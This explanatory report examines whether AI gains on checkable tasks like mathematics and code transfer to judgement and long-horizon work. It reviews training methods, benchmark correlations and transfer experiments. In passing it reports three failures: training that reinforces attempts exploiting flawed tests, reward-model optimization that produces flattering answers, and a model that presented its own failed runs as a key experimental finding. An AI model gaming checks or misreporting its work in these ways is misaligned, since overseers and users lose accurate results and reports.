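# Whether narrow AI gains transfer to general long-horizon capability, and what follows for action now

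## What is being asked, and how AI systems are trained

Large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, are AI systems that produce text. In recent years they have improved fastest in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the result. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a problem open since 1859, that he had found with the company's model Claude. That month Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six models met the standard that Epoch AI, an organisation that studies AI progress, expects of its own employees.

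The proof could mean that AI is close to outdoing people at nearly everything. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) suggests instead that the intelligence needed for the proof may not extend far beyond abstract fields, and that models that solve the hardest problems in mathematics may still struggle to plan a wedding. Which view is closer to the truth depends largely on transfer, which is improvement at one task caused by training on another. Readers need to know how developers train these systems to understand why transfer might or might not happen.

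### Pretraining and human feedback

A language model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. In the first stage of training, pretraining, developers collect text, including books, web pages and computer code, and split it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model takes in a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token. The training program then computes a penalty, called the loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. If the text is "The capital of France is Paris" and the model gave "Paris" a probability of 0.5, the loss is 0.69; at 0.9, it is 0.11. The program adjusts all the parameters slightly to lower the loss, and repeats this over trillions of tokens.

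Nobody chooses which skills a model learns in pretraining. The text includes proofs, recipes, court judgments and family quarrels, and a model can predict all of them well only by learning some of the regularities behind each. That makes pretraining the broadest stage of training. The resulting model is awkward to use because it continues text and does not reliably answer questions, so it may well follow an exam question with more exam questions.

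Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model using people's judgments of answers. In reinforcement learning, a model produces an output and receives a number called a reward, and training adjusts the model's parameters to make high-reward outputs more probable. In RLHF, people compare two answers to the same request and mark the better one. Developers use many of these choices to train a second network, the reward model, which gives each answer a score *r*. They fit the scores so that the probability of a person preferring answer A to answer B is 1/(1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)). If A scores one point higher than B, about 73% of judges would prefer A. If it scores two points higher, about 88% would. Developers then train the language model with these scores as rewards, usually with a penalty for moving too far from the original model.

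RLHF works for any request on which people can compare answers, whether for a letter of condolence or a line of code. But the reward model only estimates what people like, and people like some answers that are wrong. If training optimizes the reward model's score hard enough, the answers get longer and more flattering without getting better.

### Training against an automatic check

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the reward model with an automatic check. A program compares the model's final answer to a mathematics problem with the known answer, or runs a set of tests on its code. In one common version, the model makes, say, sixteen attempts at the same problem, and each attempt scores 1 if it passes and 0 if it fails. If four pass, the average is 0.25, so each passing attempt is 0.75 above the average and each failing one is 0.25 below. The training program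 makes the tokens in the passing attempts more probable and those in the failing attempts less probable, in proportion to these differences. If all sixteen pass or all sixteen fail, the differences are zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. Developers therefore need a large supply of problems that the model can solve only some of the time.

The check applies only to the result, not to how the model reaches it. Useful habits, such as trying a simple case or going back over a doubtful step, can therefore become more frequent without anyone demonstrating them. Models trained this way typically write out a long passage of reasoning before they answer, which is why they are called "reasoning models".

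This kind of training requires a quick, cheap and accurate check because it uses so many attempts. If a set of software tests takes one second, a single machine can run it a million times in under twelve days, and a data centre can run thousands of machines in parallel. A new research direction, by contrast, might take a team two years to prove right or wrong. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, reinforcement learning is harder to apply when success is ill-defined or slow to confirm. An inaccurate check causes a different problem, because training reinforces whatever passes, including attempts that exploit flaws in the tests.

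Alpöge's proof is an extreme example of how much work a good check can cover. It is 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer verify every step of an argument. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reported that dozens of people had compiled the code and that several independently written programs had checked the proof and found it valid. These checks do not establish whether the proof contains ideas that would help elsewhere in mathematics, a question Williams expected mathematicians to spend months on.

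Recent progress mostly fits this account. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted trend lines to four measures of capability. On three of them, reasoning models showed a one-off jump and then improved roughly two to three times as fast as other models. Those three measures lean heavily on mathematics and programming, and Epoch AI warned that progress may not have sped up in the same way on tasks whose results are harder to check. The cause is less certain than the timing, because heavier reinforcement learning arrived within the same few months as written-out reasoning and a large increase in the computation that models use while answering.

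The fourth measure, a programming benchmark called WeirdML, showed no acceleration. It gives a model five attempts to submit working code, without outside tools, a set-up that developers have not focused on in training. The gains might therefore not have carried over even to a closely related kind of programming. But the researchers had only about a year of results from before the reasoning models, too little to rule out that they missed an acceleration.

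### From model to agent

On its own, a model only returns text. To let it act, developers place it in a harness, which is software that gives it tools and runs it in a loop. A model that acts in many steps this way is called an agent. For example, when an agent fixes a bug, the harness passes the model a description of the bug, and the model writes a command to open a file. The harness runs the command and returns the file's contents. The model then writes a correction, and the harness runs the tests. If they fail, the harness returns the error message and the model tries again, until the tests pass or the budget runs out. If the outcome can be checked, developers can apply RLVR to the whole run.

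An AI agent has more chances to fail in a long run than in a single answer. If all 100 steps of a run must succeed, and each independently has a 99% chance of success, the run succeeds 37% of the time. At 99.9% per step, it succeeds 90% of the time. This calculation is only a rough guide, because real agents can notice and repair mistakes, but it shows how a small gain in reliability can look like a large jump in what an agent can finish.

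Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, listed four drivers of progress: pretraining, reinforcement learning, test-time compute (the computation a model uses while answering) and agent scaffolding (also called the harness). Only RLVR, one form of reinforcement learning, requires an automatic check. Better pretraining could improve both number theory and wedding planning without either having helped the other.

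### Kinds of skill and kinds of task

Narrow capability is skill at one bounded kind of task, such as a satnav's skill at finding routes. General capability is skill across most intellectual tasks, including ones the system wasn't trained for. A good office manager, who can sort out both a payroll error and a dispute between departments, comes close. Both terms describe only the range of tasks, so a narrow system can still be far better than any person at its task.

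A verifiable task is one whose result someone can check quickly, cheaply and accurately, such as a sudoku. A judgement task, such as choosing a child's school, has no quick and clear check. The parents may not know for ten years whether they chose well, and they may not know even then. Many tasks lie between these. Todd (2026), in *"Unverifiable" tasks won't stop AI progress*, argues that verifiability is a matter of degree, and that the usual training methods still work on harder-to-check tasks but take longer. Measuring skill at such tasks also takes longer, because people have to do the grading. When METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, asked models to design new evaluations, its researchers had to score the designs themselves. Newsroom America reports that they considered none of the designs useful.

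A long-horizon task takes a skilled person many hours, days or longer and needs many steps that depend on one another. In a kitchen renovation, for example, a wrong measurement in the first week may only be noticed in the sixth, when the cupboards arrive. How long a task takes is separate from how easily its result can be checked. A formal proof of the Riemann hypothesis would take an enormous amount of work, but a computer could check it. Choosing a title for an article takes a minute, yet there is no automatic check for whether the title is good. Running a research programme takes a long time, and its results are hard to check.

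A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%, where length is the time a skilled person needs for the task. METR developed the best-known series of these figures, and *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated it. The series is based on a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring them.

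Benchmarks can make AI systems look more capable than they are. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, point out that many benchmarks contain only tasks that are easy to grade, and that developers sometimes train models towards the test. Much of the evidence about AI progress therefore comes from the kind of task on which RLVR works best. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared time horizons extrapolated from benchmark scores with figures for work inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's.

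Hong and colleagues tried to test models on more realistic work by giving them tasks that Epoch's staff do regularly and grading the output as they would a colleague's. The two best models met 65% of the requirements on average, a score at which a manager would still have sent the work back. They did better at coding and data analysis than at tasks involving judgement. When one of them ran a pilot experiment, it set a limit so low that 22% of its runs could not return an answer, then presented those failures as a key finding about the models under test.

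### Three hypotheses

There are three common answers to the question of transfer. V(t) denotes AI's level at verifiable tasks at time t, and J(t) denotes its level at judgement tasks and long, loosely defined projects, both relative to a human expert.

The broad-transfer hypothesis is that training on mathematics and code strengthens abilities that nearly all intellectual work uses, such as keeping track of a long argument or noticing an error. If this is right, J(t) would rise almost as fast as V(t), even in fields that developers never trained for.

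Under the lag hypothesis, gains carry over after a delay of d years, so J(t) is roughly V(t − d). Todd puts the delay at "a couple of years". The catch-up may not all come from transfer, since developers can also train the lagging skills directly, using slower and more expensive checks.

The plateau hypothesis is that gains carry over only weakly to other skills, and that J(t) levels off below expert level while V(t) keeps rising. AI would become superhuman in some narrow fields, but its weaker social judgement, taste and strategic thinking would limit it in others. Todd rejects this view, but calls it the most common argument he hears against superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) arriving soon.

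At any single date, the lag and plateau hypotheses predict a similar gap. A model that meets 65% of an employer's requirements may be on its way to 100% or near its limit, and only results from several years can show which. Each hypothesis may also hold for different skills. For example, legal drafting might lag mathematics by a year or two, while the ability to choose research questions might plateau.

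A forecast of when very capable AI will arrive has to assume one of these answers or a mixture of them, and the assumption can change the date considerably. *AI Takeoff* (ronbodkin, 2026), published on the forum LessWrong, presents a forecasting model that includes AI's skill at judging whether a result that looks good in experiments has real value. If that skill grows by 0.5 standard deviations for each year of progress at the 2025 pace, the model predicts AI that outperforms top human experts in February 2029. If it grows by 3 standard deviations, the predicted date is June 2027. For a government that needs eighteen months to recruit and train inspectors, that twenty-month difference determines whether they are ready in time. A decision about precautions also depends on how much they cost and how much loss they would prevent. People insure their houses without expecting a fire because the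 premium is small compared with the possible loss. If a precaution costs 1 unit and would prevent a loss of 50, it is worth taking, on average, at any probability above 2%, so two officials who put the probability of early arrival at 10% and 60% should both take it. If it costs 20 units, the threshold rises to 40%, and the two officials would disagree about whether to take it.

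## Telling transfer apart from many skills improving at once

A claim that skills transfer is a causal claim. If training on mathematics improved a model's legal drafting, then the drafting would have been worse without that training. Researchers can't establish this by watching one model improve at both. They also have to create a version without the mathematics training and compare the two.

### A definition and a ratio

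Suppose researchers make two copies of a model, train one of them on task A, leave the other alone, and test both on task B. Transfer from A to B is the difference between the two scores on B. To judge whether the difference is large, they can train a third copy directly on B, with as many attempts as the first copy had on A. This gives a ratio:

transfer ratio = (gain on B from training on A) ÷ (gain on B from training on B)

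Suppose the untrained copy meets 40% of the requirements on a set of contract-drafting tasks, the copy trained on mathematics meets 46%, and the copy trained on drafting meets 60%. The gains are 6 and 20 points, so the ratio is 0.3. A ratio of 1 would mean that training on mathematics improved drafting as much as training on drafting did. A ratio of 0 would mean that it didn't help, and a negative ratio would mean that it made drafting worse, which can happen because all skills share the same parameters.

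The ratio leaves out cost. If a lawyer charges $20 to grade one draft and a computer checks a mathematics answer for a cent, a developer could improve drafting more per dollar by training on mathematics, even if the ratio is only 0.3. The ratio also depends on the starting model and the amount of training, so a figure without those details means little.

Near transfer is transfer to a task that closely resembles the trained one, as when practice at fixing bugs in one programming language helps with fixing them in another. Far transfer is transfer to a task without that close resemblance, as when the same practice helps with calming an angry customer. There is no agreed measure of how similar two tasks are, and outsiders rarely know what a commercial model's training included. The distinction still matters for the three hypotheses. The broad-transfer hypothesis requires far transfer with a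 fairly high ratio. Near transfer alone would speed up work within mathematics and programming but would not improve performance on most judgement tasks.

### Why scores that rise together prove little

According to Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, Google released Gemini 3 with a table showing it ahead on nineteen benchmarks. Transfer could explain these results if practice at programming also made the model better at science questions. More computing power and more text in pretraining could also explain them, by improving many skills at once. Or Google could have collected training material for each tested skill and improved them one at a time.

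These causes can operate together, but they have different implications. If transfer is strong, performance on judgement tasks improves as a by-product of training on verifiable ones. If growth in computing power is the main cause, performance improves for as long as developers can keep adding more. If developers have to train every skill separately, a skill that is expensive to train will lag until someone pays to train it.

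Scores can correlate strongly even when two skills have nothing to do with each other. Here are invented results for five models, one released each year:

| Year of release | Chess puzzles | Finnish translation |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 34 | 27 |
| 2023 | 38 | 46 |
| 2024 | 46 | 50 |
| 2025 | 58 | 54 |
| 2026 | 74 | 73 |

The correlation between the two columns is 0.93, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship and 0 none. But both skills rise by an average of 10 points a year, from a trend value of 30 in 2022 to 70 in 2026. Subtracting the trend leaves 4, −2, −4, −2 and 4 for chess, and −3, 6, 0, −6 and 3 for Finnish. The correlation between those remainders is exactly zero, so knowing that a model is unusually good at chess for its year would not help anyone guess how good its Finnish is.

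Real benchmarks have the same problem. When Epoch AI compared the rankings of models on 17 benchmarks, the median correlation was 0.79 for pairs in the same category, such as two mathematics tests, and 0.68 for pairs from different categories. The second figure may partly reflect differences in release date rather than far transfer. Epoch AI cautions that benchmarks covering a wide range of release dates tend to correlate more. METR's time horizons, for example, cover models from 2019 to 2025, and a 2019 model will lose to a 2025 model on almost any test.

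Subtracting the trend can also remove real transfer. If each year's extra chess training had improved the Finnish a little, that improvement would be part of the upward trend, and subtracting the trend would remove it. So neither a high raw correlation nor a low adjusted one shows whether transfer occurred.

### The general factor

Psychologists faced a version of this problem in 1904, when Charles Spearman observed that people who did well on one mental test tended to do well on others. He proposed a single underlying ability, which he called *g*, to explain it. Researchers now look for a similar general factor in AI models, a single statistical dimension that accounts for much of the variation in scores across many tests.

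One common method is principal component analysis. The analyst first rescales every benchmark to have the same average and spread, so that none dominates because of its units. The analyst then computes the first component, which is the weighted sum of the benchmarks that varies most from model to model. The second component is the weighted sum that varies most among those uncorrelated with the first, and so on. If the first component has positive weights on every benchmark and captures most of the variation, one number per model summarizes the benchmark scores well.

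For two benchmarks with a positive correlation *r*, the first component's share of the variance is (1 + *r*)/2. In the example of chess and Finnish, that is 97%. An analyst who saw only this figure might conclude that a powerful general ability underlies both skills, when all they have in common is that they improved over the same period. With *k* benchmarks that all correlate equally, the share is (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)/*k*, so the general factor is largely another way of stating the average correlation, and its cause is just as ambiguous.

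*Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2023) examined 591 models on 12 tests. Every pair of tests correlated positively, with an average correlation of 0.73, compared with about 0.45 to 0.50 for tests of people. A general factor accounted for 66% of the variance, compared with 40% to 50% in people. The factor may look stronger partly because the tests were more alike, since all of them used text and none measured spatial ability, and because models gave more consistent results than people, who get tired and have bad days. Ilić and Gignac left open whether the factor reflected intelligence or only achievement, the accumulated effect of extensive learning.

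Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) provide the clearest evidence about a cause in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*. They analysed 77 models from 21 families, each a set of models that one developer trained in much the same way at different sizes. The first component captured nearly 80% of the variance, and the first three together captured about 97%. The second component gave most weight to mathematics and programming. Within each family, the first component rose in a nearly straight line with the logarithm of training compute. Since the training method stayed roughly constant within a family, scale alone can produce a strong general factor, even if no skill helped another. However, these models had only been pretrained, so the result doesn't show what RLVR does.

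Later studies tried to separate the general factor from the passage of time. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) found that the first component captured 90% of the variance among 19 models on five benchmarks, and still captured 77% after he subtracted the trend in release dates. The second component, with 7% of the original variance, separated school arithmetic and short programming problems from competition mathematics and graduate-level science. Krakauer also reported that the first component's share fell from 92% to 64% on four benchmarks once reasoning models arrived. The later figure rests on four models, which is far too few to show that skills had become less correlated.

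*One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) used a larger sample of 96 model configurations, counting the same model at different effort settings separately, and 12 benchmarks. The first component captured 79.4% of the variance. In a related analysis of only the variance the benchmarks share, adjusting for release date reduced the general factor's portion from 74.5% to 59.6%. The uncertainty interval for that change ran from a 5-point increase to a 33-point drop, so the data are compatible with release date having no effect on the factor's share. Much of the general factor seems to survive the adjustment. But models released in the same month still differ in their developers' budgets, data and skill, and a well-funded developer can improve many skills at once.

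Four of Zhu's benchmarks imitate paid professional work or tasks with many steps, and they did not form a separate factor under the rule he set in advance. An average of the other benchmarks predicted 77% of the differences between models on these four, and using three factors instead raised this to 81%. So models that do well on exams also tend to do well on simulated work. But when Zhu predicted one work benchmark, he included the other three among the predictors, which may make the link between exams and work look closer than it is.

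#### One number for general capability

Epoch AI uses these correlations to build the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines scores from many benchmarks into one number. Its basic formula, set out in Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI*, predicts a model's score on a benchmark as

1/(1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is how sharply scores rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. If α is 0.2, a model 10 points more capable should score 88%. The computer searches for the values of C, D and α that best fit all the known scores. This makes it possible to compare models that never took the same test, provided that other models link the tests together.

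The index uses an arbitrary scale that fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. According to Epoch AI, the highest score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year among models without written-out reasoning. The faster rise cannot show that training on mathematics improved other skills, because the index would rise just as fast if developers had trained each skill separately.

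The mathematics and software versions of the index can't settle the question either, because Epoch AI scales them to rise at the same pace as the general index. They show whether a model is stronger in one field than its overall score would suggest, but not whether one field is steadily pulling ahead of another, as the plateau hypothesis predicts.

#### What the second component adds

In Epoch AI's own component analysis, the first component explained only about half of the variance. The benchmarks ranged more widely than in most other studies, from understanding video to operating a computer, which may explain the lower share. The second component was barely distinguishable from noise. It had positive weights on agentic tasks and negative weights on vision and hard mathematics. The five models that scored highest on it were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, which is why the title refers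 to "Claudiness".

Epoch AI took this as weak evidence for what it calls a "contingent" world, in which developers must do separate work for each ability, and against a "deep" world, in which one underlying ability drives everything. Anthropic had concentrated on coding agents, and this did not make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics. Both worlds have precedents. DeepMind's AlphaGo was superhuman at the board game Go but could do nothing else, while models trained only to predict text overtook specialised systems on many language tasks. The text models are a case of transfer as defined above, with text prediction as task A, and the ratio must have been well over 1 for some tasks.

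Claude's gap in mathematics has since narrowed. According to Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026), Opus 4.6 and 4.7 came within one point of their general index on mathematics, after larger gaps in earlier generations. Claude models still scored above their general index on software engineering. These scores don't show whether programming skill eventually carried over to mathematics, as the lag hypothesis predicts, or Anthropic trained harder on mathematics.

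A better test would use a task that nobody trained for. Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026) describes puzzles from an undisclosed game. Models have improved on these puzzles even though developers probably never trained on that game. Models also rebuild large programs nearly as well in languages with little training data as in common ones. These results are evidence against the idea that developers train every skill separately. But they don't show which part of the training was responsible, and both tasks still have results that a computer can check. To find out what RLVR contributed, researchers need to train copies of a model on one skill and test them on another.

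### What research on people adds

Psychologists have run experiments of that kind on people since at least 1901, when Edward Thorndike and Robert Woodworth trained volunteers to estimate the areas of rectangles and then tested them on other sizes and shapes. The volunteers' improvement carried over unevenly and often weakly. Thorndike and Woodworth concluded that practice at one task helps with another only to the extent that the two share "identical elements", such as the same facts or procedures.

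More recent evidence points the same way. Giovanni Sala and Fernand Gobet pooled many studies of chess lessons, music lessons and working memory exercises. People often improved at tasks close to the ones they had practised. Gains in distant skills, such as school performance or general reasoning, shrank to roughly zero when the comparison group also did an engaging activity, which controls for attention and high expectations.

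People who do well on one kind of cognitive test consistently tend to do well on others, which is called the general factor, but practising one skill does very little to improve unrelated ones, which would be far transfer. This is the best reason not to infer transfer from correlated scores. For example, a child who is good at chess is more likely than average to be good at mathematics, but teaching a child chess does little for their mathematics.

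Explanations of the human general factor have different implications for training. If Spearman was right that a common ability lies behind all the tests, practising vocabulary improves vocabulary but not the common ability. Godfrey Thomson argued in 1916 that each test draws on a sample of many small mental processes, and that scores correlate because the samples overlap. In that case, practising for one test should improve scores on others to the extent that they use the same processes, much as Thorndike and Woodworth thought. Krakauer notes that Thomson's account treats the general factor as a real statistical pattern without assuming that a single ability causes it.

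The same is true of mutualism, a model that Han van der Maas and colleagues proposed in 2006, in which abilities help one another grow. In a simple version, reading and arithmetic would each reach 10 points alone, and each gains half a point for every point of the other. Both settle at 20, because 10 + 0.5 × 20 = 20. If better teaching raises reading's own contribution from 10 to 13, reading settles at 24 and arithmetic at 22. Arithmetic gains 2 points, half of the 4 it would have gained if the same teaching had been applied to it directly, so the transfer ratio from reading to arithmetic is 0.5. Transfer produces the general factor in this model, but a statistician with test scores from a single day would find it very hard to tell this apart from Spearman's common ability.

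The human results may not carry over to language models. A volunteer in a training study practises for perhaps twenty hours after decades of other learning, while a model may attempt millions of problems in training that can adjust all its parameters. Adults already know many of the habits that useful practice might teach, but a model fresh from pretraining may use them only occasionally. A proof and a legal argument might also share more elements when a model writes out its reasoning than they do in a human mind.

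The correlations in people and in AI models are also less comparable than they look. Krakauer points out that people in a psychological study are a sample from a natural population, whereas each AI model is an attempt to improve on earlier ones. Developers also train their models on overlapping text and aim at known benchmarks. All of this would strengthen a general factor even without transfer. But experiments on transfer should be easier to run on models, because researchers can make exact copies of a model but not of a child.

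### Two hard cases

Sometimes a model already has a skill after pretraining, and later training only brings it out. Suppose a model solves 20% of a set of logic puzzles when asked plainly, 50% after training on mathematics, and 74% after training on the puzzles themselves. The ratio of the two gains is 30/54, or 0.56. But if the original model solves 44% when the request includes a few worked examples, most of the gain from training on mathematics came from a skill it already had. Measured from 44%, training on mathematics added 6 points and training on the puzzles added 30, a ratio of 0.2.

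Both figures are correct, but they suit different purposes. 0.56 is the better measure of how useful the trained model will be, since most users don't write worked examples. For a forecast, 0.2 is safer, because training can bring out only as much as pretraining put in, so gains of this kind run out unless pretraining keeps improving. To measure new skill, researchers should therefore give the untrained copy the same help with prompting, and perhaps a little practice at the answer format, before comparing it with the others.

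A habit such as checking one's work is hard to classify as near or far transfer. A model that learned to check its proofs might begin to check the dates in a contract. This is far transfer if judged by subject, but near transfer by Thorndike and Woodworth's standard, because the procedure is the same. Under the definition, it is transfer either way if the model's work on contracts improved because of its training in mathematics.

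How much a model benefits from a habit of checking its work depends on whether it can recognise its mistakes. Suppose it makes a serious error in 30% of its contracts and 30% of its research proposals. If checking catches half of the errors in contracts, that rate falls to 15%. A weak research question rarely contradicts anything on the page, so checking might catch only a tenth of the errors in proposals, and that rate would fall only to 27%. The habit would transfer to both tasks, but the model would make serious errors in far more proposals than contracts.

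The gain also comes mostly once, because a model that already checks its work nearly every time has little room to improve that habit through more mathematics problems. The transfer ratio could therefore be high in the first months of RLVR and much lower later, even if the training stayed the same. An experiment on a small model that has never had RLVR may overstate how much further mathematics training would help a leading model that already has the habit.

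## Experiments that train one skill and test another

In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) came closest to measuring the transfer ratio in both directions. They tested whether training on mathematics improves a model's conversation, and whether training on conversation improves its mathematics. They varied the training requests and the kind of reward separately, because ordinary RLVR and RLHF models differ in both, so comparing those models can't isolate the effect of either. They kept the algorithm, the number of requests (5,000) and the number of passes through them (15) the same.

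### Mathematics and conversation

The main starting model was Qwen3-4B-Base, a small open model with four billion parameters and no training beyond pretraining. One copy was trained on competition mathematics with an automatic check of the final answer. Another was trained on the same problems, but a reward model scored each response without access to the correct answer. A third was trained with the same reward model on everyday requests, such as one for affordable places to stay in Hong Kong.

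| Training | MATH500 | AIME | HumanEval | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.6 | 7.7 | 58.5 | 4.3 | 26.5 |
| Mathematics, automatic check | 79.8 | 14.3 | 82.9 | 29.9 | 64.2 |
| Mathematics, reward model | 78.8 | 12.5 | 81.1 | 34.3 | 65.8 |
| Conversation, reward model | 79.2 | 11.7 | 82.3 | 61.2 | 79.4 |

MATH500 and AIME are sets of competition math problems, and AIME is much harder. HumanEval consists of short programming exercises. On AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard, another language model compares each response with one from a version of GPT-4, an older OpenAI model. The score is roughly the percentage of comparisons the tested model wins.

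On AlpacaEval, mathematics training with the automatic check added 25.6 points and conversation training added 56.9, a transfer ratio of 0.45. On MATH500, conversation training added 7.6 points and mathematics training added 8.2, a ratio of 0.93. Conversation training therefore seems to carry over to mathematics much better than mathematics training carries over to conversation.

Other tests give a less clear result. The ratio from mathematics to conversation is 0.71 on Arena-Hard, and the ratio from conversation to mathematics is 0.61 on AIME, so mathematics training still had an advantage on the hardest problems. The figure of 0.93 is also imprecise. When Yin and colleagues repeated one of their runs, its MATH500 score changed by 2 points, and a change of that size in the conversation-trained copy's score would move the ratio to 0.68 or 1.17. The asymmetry was clearer in a model twice as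 large, where mathematics training had ratios of 0.43 on AlpacaEval and 0.59 on Arena-Hard, compared with 0.90 for conversation training on MATH500.

A likely explanation is that the two kinds of reward carry different information. The automatic check measures only whether the final answer is right. The reward model was trained on people's preferences, and people tend to prefer answers that are correct, well reasoned, clear and complete. Training on its scores can therefore improve a model's mathematics, while the automatic check can't show whether a travel recommendation is useful.

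The benefit of the reward model also depends on the requests used in training. Replacing the check with the reward model on mathematics problems added only 4.4 points on AlpacaEval, perhaps because good solutions to the same problem can differ in few ways. On questions from a wider range of subjects, including business and history, the same replacement added 12.7 points. Training on more checkable questions did not produce a similar gain. General-Reasoner-4B, an earlier model trained from the same base on 230,000 questions with known answers, scored 30.3 on AlpacaEval, about the same as the copy trained on 5,000 mathematics problems.

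That result fits the plateau hypothesis for this one skill if developers train only on checkable questions, but they can train on other questions too. The conversation copy did much better because people had already compared a large number of answers, and the reward model made those comparisons reusable. This is direct training with a check that takes more work, mostly at the start.

Even the ratio of 0.45 may overstate how much mathematics training improves conversation. About a quarter of the untrained model's responses on Arena-Hard hit the length limit, compared with 3% after mathematics training, so some of the gain may have come from learning to finish an answer. Yin and colleagues also trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small model that could already hold a conversation. Mathematics training raised its AlpacaEval score from 20.8 to 23.3, while conversation training raised it to 35.1,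 so the ratio of the gains was 0.17. On Arena-Hard the ratio was 0.06.

The Llama figures are probably a better guide to what more mathematics training would do for a commercial chatbot, which can already converse. But this model's mathematics improved by only about 3 points, so there was less improvement to transfer. Transfer can also be negative from a different starting point. When Yin and colleagues trained the conversation copy further on mathematics, its AlpacaEval score fell from 61.2 to 52.2, although its Arena-Hard score hardly changed.

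### Learning to finish a task

Those models gave a single response to each request. An agent that works for hours also has to keep track of every requirement and notice when it has broken something. Mehta, Ritchie and Chen (2026), in *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks*, tested whether practising these skills carries over to software tasks from other sources. They started with Kimi K2.7 Code, a trillion-parameter open model that its developer had already specialised for programming.

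They trained it on 1,700 tasks written by experts for Surge AI, the company where all three work. In 1,000 of the tasks, the agent had to make a specified change to existing software. In the other 700, it had to produce a result in a command-line environment, where users type instructions to the computer. The agent never saw the tests of the requested work. For the first group, the reward was

reward = (1 if every test of existing behaviour passes, otherwise 0) × (share of tests of the requested change that pass)

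An agent that passes 3 of 12 requested tests and breaks nothing gets a reward of 0.25, while one that passes all 12 but fails one of 100 tests of existing behaviour gets 0. Without this rule, an agent could earn reward by adding new features that break old ones. The command-line tasks had no existing behaviour to protect, so their reward was the share of criteria met.

The partial credit makes difficult tasks more useful for training. The model made eight attempts at each task. If each attempt has a 10% chance of passing every test, there is a 43% chance that all eight fail, and a pass-or-fail reward would then give the model nothing to learn from. With partial credit, an attempt that passes nine tests still earns more reward than one that passes three.

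After one pass through the tasks, the model scored higher on all six benchmarks that Mehta and colleagues tried:

| Benchmark | Kind of task | Tasks | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro | Fixing problems in existing software | 731 | 60.1% | 64.8% |
| DeepSWE | Adding features to existing software | 113 | 31.0% | 43.4% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Command-line work | 89 | 67.4% | 82.0% |
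| Terminal-Bench 3 | Harder command-line work | 74 | 1.4% | 12.1% |
| Terminal-Bench 4 | Revised version of Terminal-Bench 3 | 66 | 0.0% | 7.6% |
| SWE-Marathon | Building complete systems | 20 | 5.0% | 25.0% |

SWE-Marathon differs most from the training. Agents get up to ten hours per task, far longer than anything the model had practised, and the researchers used a harness that was not part of the training. The model completed 1 of the 20 tasks before the training and 5 after it. With so few tasks, a difference this large would occur about 9% of the time if the training had no effect. The evidence from all the benchmarks together is much stronger. The average gain was 7 percentage points (95% confidence interval 3 to 11), counting the two related versions of Terminal-Bench as one benchmark.

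Mehta and colleagues conclude that the model carried over "a way of finishing work", not knowledge of particular fields. Their main evidence is that the original model had usually come close to completing the tasks it failed. Across its 83 failed runs on DeepSWE, the median run passed 86% of the tests for the requested feature, and 84% of the runs left all existing behaviour intact. In one task with 20 requirements, the original model built nearly the whole feature but put two functions in the wrong place, so it failed 16 of 137 tests. The trained model put them where the instructions specified and passed all 137.

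The researchers also found that the two versions checked their work differently. In a physics simulation task, the original model mistakenly treated a two-dimensional problem as one-dimensional, then tested its program against data based on the same mistake. The trained model chose a two-dimensional solution, worked out which input would produce it, and used the pair as an independent test. No training task had involved such simulations. The trained model also took fewer steps (a median of 98 on DeepSWE, compared with 150 for the original), so it wasn't succeeding just by working longer.

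These examples make the explanation plausible but don't prove it. The researchers concentrated on tasks that only the trained model solved, which shows what its successes looked like but not how common the new habits were. They also didn't train a comparison copy without the gate or without the detailed requirements, so it's unclear whether either feature caused the improvement. Each result comes from one test run after one training run, and Surge AI sells such training data. Both the training and the tests involved software, so the improvement is mostly near transfer. If the model learned a general way of finishing work, the training should also help in other fields.

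### From office work to software

An earlier experiment from the same company tested transfer in the opposite direction, from office tasks to software engineering. In *Cross-Benchmark Generalization in Long-Horizon Agents*, Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues (2026) trained an open model, Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, on 363 tasks involving spreadsheets, documents, calendars and web searches. A successful run typically took 30 to 40 steps. None of the tasks involved software engineering, yet the model's score on SWE-Bench Pro rose from 20.5% to 26.3%, or about 42 more tasks out of 731. Its score on Terminal-Bench 2 rose from 44.9% to 47.7%, a gain small enough that it could be due to chance.

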